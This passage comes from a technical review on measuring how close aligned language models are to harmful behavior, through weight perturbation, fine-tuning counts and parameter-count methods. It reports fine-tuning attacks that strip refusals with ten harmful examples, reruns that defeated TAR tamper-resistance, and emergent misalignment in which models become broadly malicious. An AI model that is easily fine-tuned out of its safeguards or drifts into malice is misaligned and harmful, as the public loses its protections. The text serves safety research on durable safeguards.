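### Neighborhoods with many improved models

The calculation is so unfavorable because it assumes that only one direction leads to the target behavior. If many directions do, a random step has a better chance. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that this is the case for some abilities of large language models. They define the solution density δ(m) as the probability that a random perturbation ε improves the model's score s by at least m:

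δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Each perturbation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight. The experiment used 1,000 such perturbations for each of several Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and tested the perturbed models on mathematical reasoning. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Countdown, in which the model must write an arithmetic expression that produces a given number.

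The density rose steadily with model size. Almost every perturbation of the small models made performance worse, but the large models had many better versions nearby, which Gan and Isola call a thicket. Among 500 perturbations of each model, the share that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0 percent for the smallest model to 64 percent for the largest. On Countdown, it rose from 8 to 60 percent.

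Part of this rise comes from greater tolerance of noise rather than nearness to something better. A perturbation that changed nothing would count as matching the original, and one that changed some answers without changing the model's real ability would score at least as well about half the time by luck. A share of 60 or 64 percent is therefore weaker evidence of nearness than it seems. The density of perturbations that gain at least five percentage points is better evidence, and it also rose with size.

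Comparing model sizes is also complicated because the noise moved larger models farther. The noise per weight was the same for every model, but larger models have more weights, so the smallest model moved a distance of about 112 and the largest about 894. Unlike Peng and colleagues, Gan and Isola did not scale the noise to each layer's norm. The larger models did better despite moving farther in absolute terms, but they may not have moved farther relative to the size of their own weights.

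Selecting the best perturbations also exaggerates the gains, because the top scorers among hundreds of candidates score well partly by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) guards against this by scoring 300 perturbations of each of 18 models on one set of questions, then retesting each model's best 20 on another. On GSM8K, 12 of the models had some perturbations that still beat the original. On average, only a fifth of the selected perturbations did.

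Some of the improvements come only from correcting the answer's format. Gan and Isola took a majority vote among the 50 best of 3,000 perturbed copies of a three-billion-weight model and compared the result with the original model on 1,319 GSM8K problems. On 19.0 percent of the problems, the original had the right number but wrote it in a format that the scoring program rejected. On another 12.3 percent, the original's answer was wrong and the combined models got it right. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtain similar gains by randomly shifting the output scores of a model whose weights are unchanged.

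Even a shallow change can matter for nearness, since a refusal may depend more on how a reply begins than on what the model knows. Gan and Isola consider a related possibility, that noise restores abilities that earlier training suppressed, and cite Tice and colleagues (2025) on models that underperform because of such training. They doubt this explains their own results, because their method also improves a base model from the OLMo 3 family, whose training data and procedure are public.

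None of their tasks measures refusal, so the results do not show that compliant networks are common around an aligned model. The basins that Peng and colleagues found suggest that they are rare, at least for small steps and plain harmful requests. One likely reason for the difference is that a model with middling accuracy in mathematics has many answers close to the border between right and wrong, so slight noise can change them in either direction. An aligned model, by contrast, usually refuses a plain harmful request by a wide margin.

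The thickets also bear on the drift hypothesis, because most perturbations that helped with one task hurt others. The rankings of 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including programming, story writing and chemistry, agreed less with one another as models grew. Gan and Isola point out that this variety can exist where the overall training loss is flat, because gains on some tasks offset declines on others. A model that drifts without any change in its loss could therefore still change its behavior on particular tasks, though this doesn't establish whether the drift would bring it near a new goal.

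The behaviors found near a network in parameter space also depend on its training data. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves and then tested them on a straight line. An untrained network had no good solutions nearby. A network trained on several kinds of curve, such as waves and ramps, had neighbors that continued the line in many different ways, some correct. A network trained only on straight lines already continued the line almost perfectly, but its neighbors varied very little.

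### When no sample shows the behavior

Suppose an experimenter randomly perturbs an aligned model 1,000 times, and none of the perturbed models complies with harmful requests. If a share p of all such models complied, the chance of drawing none of them would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The experimenter can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such models comply. The general method for such limits is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Chen and colleagues also used for their guarantee about random directions.

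The limit applies only to the noise level of the experiment. In high dimensions, random perturbations with the same noise level have nearly the same length. With seven billion weights and a standard deviation of 0.005, the length is about 418 and typically varies by less than 0.01. The 1,000 samples therefore test networks at nearly the same distance from the model, and none much closer. To cover other distances, an experimenter has to repeat the sampling at other noise levels, as Peng and colleagues did by varying α.

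Even then, a low rate does not mean that the target is far away. A model might comply as soon as its weights have moved by 0.03 in one particular direction, whatever happens in the others. With noise of 0.003 per weight, a random step is about 251 long, but the probability that its component in that direction exceeds 0.03, or ten standard deviations, is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. No feasible number of samples would find a compliant network, although a step of 0.03 in the right direction reaches one.

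Random sampling would also fail to detect such a model moving closer to compliance. If drift halved the distance from 0.03 to 0.015, the expected number of compliant networks in 1,000 samples would rise from about 10⁻²⁰ to 0.0003, but the experimenter would almost certainly find none either before or after the drift.

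## Fine-tuning until the behavior appears

Random sampling will almost never find a network with the target behavior if it is in only one particular direction from the trained model, but gradient descent on examples of the behavior can. The number of training steps, examples or tokens needed before the behavior appears measures how near the model is to it. The training data can demonstrate the behavior or bring it out incidentally.

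### Recording the first crossing

Let A be a fully specified training procedure, and let Aₙ(θ) be the weights it produces from θ after n steps. With the score S and threshold τ that define the target set, the fine-tuning cost is

C_A(θ) = min {n : S(Aₙ(θ)) ≥ τ}.

An experimenter can estimate it as follows:

1. Fix the training data, the optimizer, the learning rate and the total budget. Decide whether training changes all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original ones stay frozen.
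2. Score the model before any training.
3. Train it, and score it at short intervals on requests that do not occur in the training data.
4. Record the first evaluation at which the score reaches the threshold, and check that the model still has its general abilities.
5. Repeat the run with several random seeds, which change the order of the training examples.
6. Report the share of runs that have crossed the threshold as a function of the budget spent.

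A model can seem to lack a behavior before fine-tuning only because of how it was tested, so the starting score must be measured carefully. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. One TAR checkpoint was supposed to have lost its knowledge of hazardous biology, and it scored about 25 percent on four-choice questions, the rate expected from guessing. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, read its full answers and found an accuracy above 45 percent. If the threshold for the behavior is 45 percent accuracy, this checkpoint needed no fine-tuning to reach it.

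The interval between evaluations limits how precisely anyone can time a crossing. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) scored eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of training. Most earlier evaluations scored models only before and after training, so they could not distinguish a safeguard that failed at step 50 from one that failed at step 400. But some crossings happen within five steps, and an evaluation every 100 steps would show only that they happened in the first 100.

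Some runs don't cross within the budget. Statisticians call these runs censored, because they need more training than the budget allows but how much more is unknown. Leaving them out makes a model look nearer than it is. Suppose an experimenter trains a model with ten seeds for up to 500 steps, and six runs cross, at steps 40, 60, 80, 120, 200 and 350. Those six average 142 steps, but only half of the ten runs have crossed by step 200. Counting the other four as crossings at step 500 would also be wrong, because the true number for each is larger and unknown.

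If every run lasts equally long, the success curve is just the fraction that has crossed. If some runs stop early, for instance because a computer fails, the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical statistics uses the part of each run that exists:

F(n) = 1 − ∏ (1 − dᵢ/rᵢ).

The product includes all evaluations up to step n. dᵢ is the number of runs that cross at evaluation i, and rᵢ is the number that were still running and had not crossed just before that evaluation. In the example, if one of the four runs that did not cross had stopped at step 100, the estimated share of crossings by step 500 would rise from 60 to 65 percent.

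The estimator assumes that runs that stop early would have continued like the others. This assumption fails when training ruins the model, because a model that writes gibberish is unlikely to show the target behavior later. In one such case, Dahlgren and Muhamed found that a TAR model kept an average safety score of 0.917 out of 1 during fine-tuning, but its average score on general questions was only 0.144. Experimenters should report ruined models separately from censored runs.

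Dahlgren and Muhamed penalize this kind of failure by multiplying safety by capability at each evaluation and taking the area under the resulting curve. The TAR model ranks last of the eleven on this measure. The area is useful for comparing defenses but can't replace the crossing time, because a model that starts with low safety and stays there can have the same area as one that starts high and collapses. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models sometimes recover temporarily during training, so a first crossing may be a brief fluctuation. Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for two or three evaluations would guard against this.

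### From ten examples to 300 million tokens

The best-known counts come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then tested each model on 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that received a 5.

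| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |

For Llama, the ten-example run took only five gradient steps. Runs with more examples also took more steps, so the table does not separate the effect of more examples from the effect of longer training.

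Peng and colleagues reported 85.2 percent compliance for the same Llama model after ten harmful examples. At a threshold of 80 percent, the model needs ten examples by their keyword test but fifty by the GPT-4 ratings. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, since a reply can count as compliant under the keyword test without earning the highest harmfulness rating.

Ordinary training data can also weaken refusals. After one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, Llama's share of highly harmful replies rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Both models crossed a 10 percent threshold without any training on harmful examples, but neither reached 50 percent before training ended, so both runs are censored at that threshold.

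Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data greatly increases the fine-tuning needed to instill it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they filtered out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology, but their general abilities did not measurably suffer. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstand. Attackers usually undo those safeguards within several hundred steps.

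If the threshold is a score that the filtered models never reached, these runs are censored at 10,000 steps, and the number of steps needed could be slightly or enormously higher. Those 10,000 steps used only about 0.05 percent as many tokens as the original training. The filtered models' scores may still have risen during fine-tuning, so they might cross a lower threshold within 10,000 steps.

The contrast with refusals makes sense if most fine-tuning leaves a model's abilities in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who say that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around existing capabilities. A chatbot that refuses can already follow instructions, so harmful fine-tuning only has to change when it follows them, whereas a filtered model has to learn facts. Filtered models can still use those facts when they are in the prompt, for example in documents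 from a web search. The same model can therefore be far from answering from memory but very near to answering from documents in its prompt.

### Timing emergent misalignment

A target behavior can also appear without any example of it in the training data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad output makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in models they had trained to write insecure code, and other researchers have since produced it with bad medical and financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026), who argue that the broad misbehavior is easier to induce than misbehavior confined to the training task. If that is right, a broadly misbehaving network may be nearer to the original model, measured by fine-tuning, than one that gives bad advice only about medicine.

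Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical data that were clean, mildly bad or strongly bad. Every two training steps, a judge model scored the fine-tuned model from 0 to 100 on hallucination (making up facts) and "evil" (intending to harm or manipulate). On the bad medical data, the evil score began to rise between steps 14 and 16. By step 20, it had reached 31 with the mildly bad data and 47 with the strongly bad data. It stayed near zero with clean data.

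Park and colleagues report that hallucination preceded malicious behavior by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. But hallucination spiked from step 2 and the evil score started to rise by step 16, so the onsets were at most seven checkpoints apart. The reported lead must refer to later points on the curves, perhaps the peaks. Someone who planned to stop training at the first sign of hallucination would therefore have far less than 18 checkpoints of warning.

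Park and colleagues propose hallucination as an early warning of malice. They argue that it appears first because it is the easier change: alignment training only suppresses the base model's tendency to make things up, while malice requires overwriting deeply trained constraints. A simpler explanation is that bad medical advice contains false claims, so training on it teaches hallucination directly and malice only indirectly. The mathematics results also weaken the case for a warning signal, because hallucination rose above 60 but no malicious behavior followed, and the evil score stayed below 0.75. Park and colleagues date the onset of malice in mathematics to steps 160 to 186, but any threshold of 1 or more would leave those runs censored.

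*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to treat such timings cautiously. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples first seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of this speed came from a difference in response length between datasets. When the experimenters equalized the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also describes emergent misalignment as highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so a change in a crossing time may come from the dataset rather than the model.

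### Why the count is not a property of the model alone

Changing only the fine-tuning data can reverse which of two models looks nearer to the target behavior. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama on ten explicitly harmful examples. After five passes, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful replies to 88.8 percent of instructions and Llama to 50.0 percent. With ten examples that had no harmful content, the rates after five passes were 49.1 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 percent for Llama. After ten passes on those examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the higher rate again, at 87.3 percent against 68.2 percent. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users choose only the number of passes, so the two models were trained by different procedures.

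Adding harmless data to the harmful examples increases the fine-tuning needed to produce harmful behavior. After training on 100 harmful examples alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful replies 91.8 percent of the time. Mixing in 50 examples of safe behavior reduced this to 26.4 percent. A count of harmful examples is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the rest of the data.

The outcome of a fine-tuning attack also depends on chance. In their work on durability, Qi and colleagues repeated three published attacks on a TAR model, using the original code and five random seeds for each attack. In the original tests, two attacks had failed completely and one had partly recovered the hazardous knowledge, reaching about 45 percent accuracy. With new seeds, the best run of every attack exceeded 60 percent, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The original results fell within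 the range of the new ones, so they were probably accurate reports of unlucky runs. If an attack succeeds in 30 percent of runs, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.

Qi and colleagues then changed the training software and, separately, the learning rate schedule. Both changes made attacks on TAR succeed more consistently. The researchers traced part of TAR's apparent strength to the first few steps of training, when very large gradients made the loss jump and probably damaged the model. A model can therefore be hard to fine-tune because a particular optimizer becomes unstable near the starting point, even if compliant or knowledgeable networks are close by.

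Other evidence suggests that the learning-rate schedule sometimes matters less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on narrow bad data with several schedules. As the training loss fell, the models generally became more harmful on unrelated questions. At a similar loss, the alternative schedules did not produce much safer models. Plotting the target behavior against training loss as well as steps may therefore remove some of the differences between procedures. However, the results fluctuated more as the loss became small, so loss is also an imprecise measure of training progress.

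#### How the starting point affects the speed

Even with a fixed procedure, the cost does not grow in simple proportion to distance. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived how a small training step changes the probability that a model gives an aligned reply. At each point in a reply, the change contains the factor

p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the reply will end up aligned. The factor is 0.25 when p is one half but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. Other things being equal, the same push changes the behavior of an undecided model 250 times as much as that of a model that almost always refuses. This helps explain why compliance can stay near zero for many steps and then rise abruptly.

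Two models with the same test score can need different amounts of fine-tuning before they comply. Suppose that the probability of compliance, q, is 0.1 percent for one model and 0.001 percent for another, and that training raises the log-odds of compliance, ln(q/(1 − q)), at the same constant rate in both. The first model starts at −6.9 and the second at −11.5, and each complies half the time when it reaches 0. The second needs two thirds more steps, although a test with a few hundred requests would most likely find no compliance in either.

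The cost also depends on what earlier training changed inside the network. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* splits a layer's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input, into components ranked by how much they vary between inputs. Its theory predicts that after T steps of relearning, the recovered share of a component's change is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ is the component's standard deviation and c is a constant. A component with a tenth of the standard deviation then takes 100 times as many steps to recover by the same share. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, components with high variance often recovered more than 90 percent of what unlearning had changed, and components with low variance recovered much less.

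The practical gains are less clear than the theory. One unlearning method cut the model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 27.3 percent, but retraining on related facts restored it to 55.8 percent. Restricting the unlearning loss to low-variance components lowered accuracy after retraining only slightly, to 52.0 percent. A separate technique, which removes high-variance components from the gradients, lowered it to 37.2 percent, and using both techniques lowered it to 31.6 percent.

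#### The minimum over a stated family

Since no single procedure gives the model's true cost, an experimenter can define a family 𝓕 of procedures and report the smallest cost among them:

C_𝓕(θ) = min C_A(θ) over all A in 𝓕.

The family might include several datasets, learning rates and optimizers, with and without adapters. Enlarging the family can lower the minimum but not raise it, so the result is an upper bound on what a better attacker would need. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to a safe's rating. A safe rated TL-15 is certified to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

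Averages over procedures can hide the result that matters most. TAR's original evaluation averaged over 28 attacks. Twenty trained on the same data with different settings, and only two used adapters. Both of those two largely defeated the safeguard but made up only 7 percent of the average.

An attacker who tries many procedures also uses computing time on the failed runs, so an experimenter should report the total computing time alongside the length of the shortest successful run. For a developer with one planned course of training, the success curve over random seeds is more informative, because the shortest successful run would exaggerate the risk if only one seed in a hundred crosses the threshold.

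### Revealing a behavior or teaching it

Enough training can teach a network almost anything, so producing the behavior by fine-tuning does not by itself show that the model was near it. If the behavior appears after little training, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had, or the ability may just be easy to learn from scratch. Control experiments can distinguish these explanations.

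The most direct control is a model that never had the behavior, trained in the same way. Lee and colleagues used this control in their experiment with Korean, where a formerly bilingual network relearned the language much faster than networks that had never learned it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues can serve as the control for hazardous biology. If a model with suppressed knowledge recovers it within a few hundred steps and a filtered model does not acquire it within 10,000, the short run mostly revealed knowledge the first model already had. However, the filters removed more than necessary, so the filtered models may also lack background knowledge that would make the dangerous facts easier to learn, which would make the gap between the two models look too large.

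This control is hard to build for refusals. A model that never learned to follow instructions would be a poor chatbot, and one that follows harmless instructions already has most of what it needs to follow harmful ones. Training on unrelated data may be a better comparison.

Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has truly lost an ability, training it on data with no information about that ability should not restore it. They tested this with RepNoise, a method that tries to turn a model's internal features for harmful questions into random noise. Training on only 100 harmless examples largely restored the ability to answer harmful questions, which the examples could not have taught. A TAR model also recovered much of its hazardous knowledge after training on the biology text that TAR was designed to let it keep. This test is a little weaker, since general biology may help a model work out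 some of the answers. Failing to restore an ability with unrelated data does not prove that the ability is gone, because other data might still bring it out.

As another control, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* removes a set of facts from a model, retrains it on 80 percent of them, and tests it on the other 20 percent. The two parts overlap as little as possible, so improvement on the held-out facts mostly comes from knowledge that was still in the weights. An experimenter can also shuffle the answers among the training questions. This keeps the style and subject of the data but removes the facts, so a model that improves has not learned the answers from the data. Shuffling is less informative about refusals, because a model can learn to stop refusing even when the answers don't match the questions.

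For emergent misalignment, the control data should match the bad data in everything except the fault. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on matched secure code. On one behavioral measure, the secure-code models stayed near the original. A second measure fell by an average of 65 percent with insecure code, but it also fell somewhat with secure code, so part of the drop comes from fine-tuning on code in general.

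A model's training history can also reduce the amount of fine-tuning needed to produce a behavior, without leaving a clear sign in how the model behaves beforehand. Huang and colleagues predict that a model that was once aligned will realign faster after later training has weakened its alignment, and they report this effect in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. This is a real difference in nearness, and an experimenter can detect it by comparing the model with one that never had the behavior. When comparing checkpoints, though, the experimenter has to know whether earlier training included the target behavior. Otherwise, a late checkpoint could need little fine-tuning because it retains effects of that earlier training, even if it has not moved toward anything new.

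### Cheaper predictors

Running every procedure with every seed on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so a measurement on the original model that predicts how much fine-tuning the behavior requires would be useful. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations that test questions produced before narrow fine-tuning and projected them onto 150 random directions. A linear model then predicted from these projections how aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. It explained 22 to 52 percent of the variance in alignment scores, depending on the training data and the test.

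This prediction identifies which questions a model is likely to answer badly after fine-tuning. Because it explains only differences between questions, it does not show which of two models will start answering badly sooner. Zhang and colleagues also studied only adapters and analyzed one layer at a time. To predict how much fine-tuning a model needs before it shows the behavior, they would have to repeat the analysis across many models or checkpoints with known crossing times.

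A second approach runs only the beginning of the fine-tuning and extrapolates. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before and after some training, and exaggerates the difference:

amplified = after + α(after − before).

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, during reinforcement learning. The original model refused a mildly hostile request in all 50,000 attempts, as did the model 5 percent of the way through training. By the end of training, the model complied once in 100 attempts. When Goodfire amplified the change from the first 5 percent of training, with α = 20, the model complied once in 25 attempts.

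The formula adds 21 times the early change to the original scores. If the scores had changed at a constant rate, this would correspond to 105 percent of the run. Amplification correctly predicted the behavior, but at four times its final rate. Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviors and warns that it overestimates how common they are. It could help an experimenter choose which target behaviors to test with full fine-tuning, but the amplified rate does not measure distance.

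Any predictor of how much fine-tuning a model needs before the behavior appears must be tested against measured amounts on models it was not fitted to. VISAGE has been tested this way on only two models. Weight distance, another candidate for predicting relearning, requires a reference model. Tests of the drift hypothesis should use checkpoints that have equal test scores but need different amounts of fine-tuning, because a predictor that only recovers the test score could not distinguish them.

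## Counting the dimensions, parameters and bits a behavior needs

Most of the fine-tuning runs described so far could adjust millions or billions of weights. An experimenter can instead train only a few numbers and look for the smallest count that still produces the target behavior. This count measures how much someone has to specify to make the model misbehave, which neither distance nor training time measures directly.

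### Training in a random subspace

In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained networks inside random low-dimensional slices of parameter space. Training usually succeeded once the slice had more than a certain number of dimensions, which they called the intrinsic dimension. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, call it the threshold training dimension and explain why it exists. Applied to a target behavior, their procedure has five steps:

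1. Start from the checkpoint's weights θ and draw d random directions in parameter space, each of length 1.
2. Train only d numbers z₁, …, z_d, which set how far the weights move along each direction. The network's weights are then θ + Az, where the columns of A are the random directions. Every z starts at zero, so training begins at the checkpoint itself.
3. Record whether the best network found in the run belongs to the target set.
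4. Repeat the run with new random directions, and for a range of values of d.
5. Report the smallest d at which the share of successful runs reaches 1 − δ, for example 90 percent.

Larsen and colleagues did this for small image classifiers with about 20,000 to 272,000 weights, using a chosen accuracy as the target. As d grew, the success rate jumped from 0 to 1 over a narrow range. Higher target accuracies needed more dimensions, but the thresholds were a small fraction of the number of weights.

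These thresholds are approximate. The optimizer can miss a good network in the slice, which makes the threshold look too high. There were also few runs. The smallest classifier had ten at each value of d, but the largest had only three, and two successes were enough to pass. With three runs, a slice size that works half the time has a 50% chance of passing.

Larsen and colleagues trained networks normally for 4, 8 or 16 steps, which they call burn-in, and then drew the random directions around the new weights. For high target accuracies, each increase in burn-in generally lowered the threshold, the number of dimensions needed, even though 16 steps cover only 2,048 images. But burn-in gave no apparent advantage to a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Burn-in also lowers the starting loss, so these experiments do not show whether the threshold can distinguish checkpoints that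 perform equally well.

### Width counts as much as distance

In three-dimensional space, a random line almost never hits a given line, but a random plane almost always does, because the plane's 2 dimensions and the line's 1 add up to the space's 3. In general, a random flat slice of dimension d almost always meets a flat target of dimension n if d + n is at least D, the total number of dimensions. Real target sets are curved and limited in size, so Larsen and colleagues replace n with the target's local angular dimension, which depends on the checkpoint.

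To define it, imagine standing at the checkpoint θ and marking the direction of every point in the target set T. The marks form a patch U on a sphere of radius 1. Now draw a random vector g whose D components each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The local angular dimension is

d_local(T, θ) = (E[max g·u over all u in U])².

If the target surrounds the checkpoint in every direction, this is about D. If the target is a single point, it is zero. A theorem about random slices then gives the threshold:

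d* = D − d_local(T, θ).

A random slice with fewer than d* dimensions almost certainly misses the target set. A slice with more dimensions might still miss it by passing through a gap, so a target set with holes or separate pieces can have a higher threshold than the formula gives.

Larsen and colleagues compare the problem to looking at the night sky in a random direction and hoping to see the moon. The chance is higher if the observer is closer to the moon, but also if the moon is larger.

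They calculate both effects for a bowl-shaped loss, where the target set is an ellipsoid. Let R be the distance from the checkpoint to the bottom of the bowl, and rᵢ the target's radius along axis i, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it is steep. The local angular dimension is then at least about

Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²).

An axis contributes almost 1 to this sum if the target extends much farther than R along it, and almost 0 if the target extends much less than R.

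Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, with 900 flat axes (r² = 10,000) and 100 steep ones (r² = 1). At R = 10, the flat axes contribute 891.1 and the steep ones 1.0, so the threshold is at most about 1,000 − 892.1, or 108. At R = 2, the contributions are 899.6 and 20.0, and the threshold is at most about 80. Moving five times closer therefore lowers the bound by 28. If 50 of the steep axes were flat instead, the bound at R = 10 would fall by 49, to 59. A checkpoint can therefore have a low threshold because the target set is wide, even if it is not especially near. The comparison is rough, since the bound becomes looser as R shrinks and the true threshold at R = 2 may be well below 80.

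Larsen and colleagues show that in the extreme case of a perfectly flat, unlimited target, the threshold training dimension depends on the target's dimension and not on its distance from the checkpoint. A 900-dimensional target of this kind in a 1,000-dimensional space has a threshold of 100, whether the checkpoint is 1 or 1,000 away from it. The threshold would therefore not change if drift brought a network closer to such a target.

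### Parameter counts in language models

Language models can often improve at a task when very few of their parameters are trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one can be closed by training only some randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters can close up to half of the gap, while closing 95 percent takes thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped logistic curve describes the relationship. This gradual rise is compatible with the sharp transition that Larsen and colleagues found, because their transition occurs at a fixed target accuracy and moves to higher dimensions as that target increases. A parameter count, like a count of training examples, therefore needs a stated threshold.

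Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower with a specially built adapter. A widely used kind of adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix it adapts. Even at its smallest setting, it trains about three million numbers in an eight-billion-weight Llama model. The new adapter, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

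W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W that identifies the directions in which W acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. If all the matrices share a single v, training adjusts the whole model through one number.

Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91 percent accuracy on the school math word problems of GSM8K. The size of the gain is unclear because Morris and colleagues give the model's accuracy before this training as 76 percent in the text but 88.2 percent in the results table. The gain was therefore either 15 percentage points or about three.

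Their averages over six mathematics benchmarks are more informative:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

The two models have the same number of weights and started only about three points apart. To reach an average of about 50 percent, Instruct needed 13 numbers and Math needed more than 196. A parameter count can separate models with similar starting scores. Some of the difference may come from answer format, since the Math model has not had the same training in following instructions.

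The training method also affects the count. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers that it writes itself. When they instead trained the same 13 numbers by having the model imitate written solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K reached only 83 percent. They suggest that imitation wastes capacity because the model must learn every detail of a solution's wording. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about whether the answer is right.

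This advantage depends on the model sometimes succeeding before training. If every attempt earns zero reward, the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the model. A chat model that never complies in any attempt would therefore need an infinite number of parameters by this method, even if imitating ten harmful examples were enough to change its behavior.

#### One constant push per layer

Another way to limit the change is to make it the same for every input. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* tests a shift adapter, which learns one vector for each layer and adds it to the layer's activations at every position in the text. This is equivalent to adding a set of bias weights. The model can still respond differently to different inputs, but the differences have to come from the later layers, which training does not change.

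Across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and 18 models, the shift raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, and LoRA reached 74.5 percent. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift had about 40,000 trainable numbers and LoRA had 9.2 million. Training all the weights under the same protocol reached 71.8 percent. Since training all the weights gives far more freedom than either adapter, this ranking probably reflects both what each method could achieve and how successful its training runs were.

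The paper also splits the change a trained LoRA makes to activations into an average over all inputs and a remainder that varies by input. On the 17 tasks, the average alone kept 85 percent of the improvement, and the remainder alone kept 61 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so more than one change to the model can produce much of the same improvement.

The constant push could explain the neural thickets that Gan and Isola found around large models. If a model already has an ability and only needs a push to use it, some random perturbations will push it in a suitable direction. Different pushes would bring out different abilities, which would also explain why so many of the neighbors specialize in different tasks.

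Two behaviors test the limits of this account because no model could have learned their particular rules in pretraining. One was a cipher that replaces the first letter of a word, and the other was a table that pairs words arbitrarily. When the experimenters kept only the average part of LoRA's change, the model retained 74 percent of the improvement on the cipher and the table, compared with 88 percent on traits such as answering in a certain language or persona and 92 percent on simple transformations such as copying the input.

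However, a shift trained directly on the cipher or the table worked as well as LoRA. The paper interprets this to mean that the shift stores the rule and the model supplies the ability to apply it. A constant shift can therefore teach something new, so its success doesn't prove that the model already had the behavior. The shift may succeed just because the rule is short. A cipher that rearranges the 26 letters of the alphabet at random has a key of only about 88 bits.

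### Description length

Counting parameters treats a parameter that training barely uses the same as one that carries a lot of information. Description length instead measures information in bits. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same untrained model, training procedure and questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that answer, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next one.

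An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. An answer that the model considers certain costs nothing, one with a probability of one half costs one bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 costs about ten. For n examples with questions xᵢ and answers yᵢ, the total is

L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

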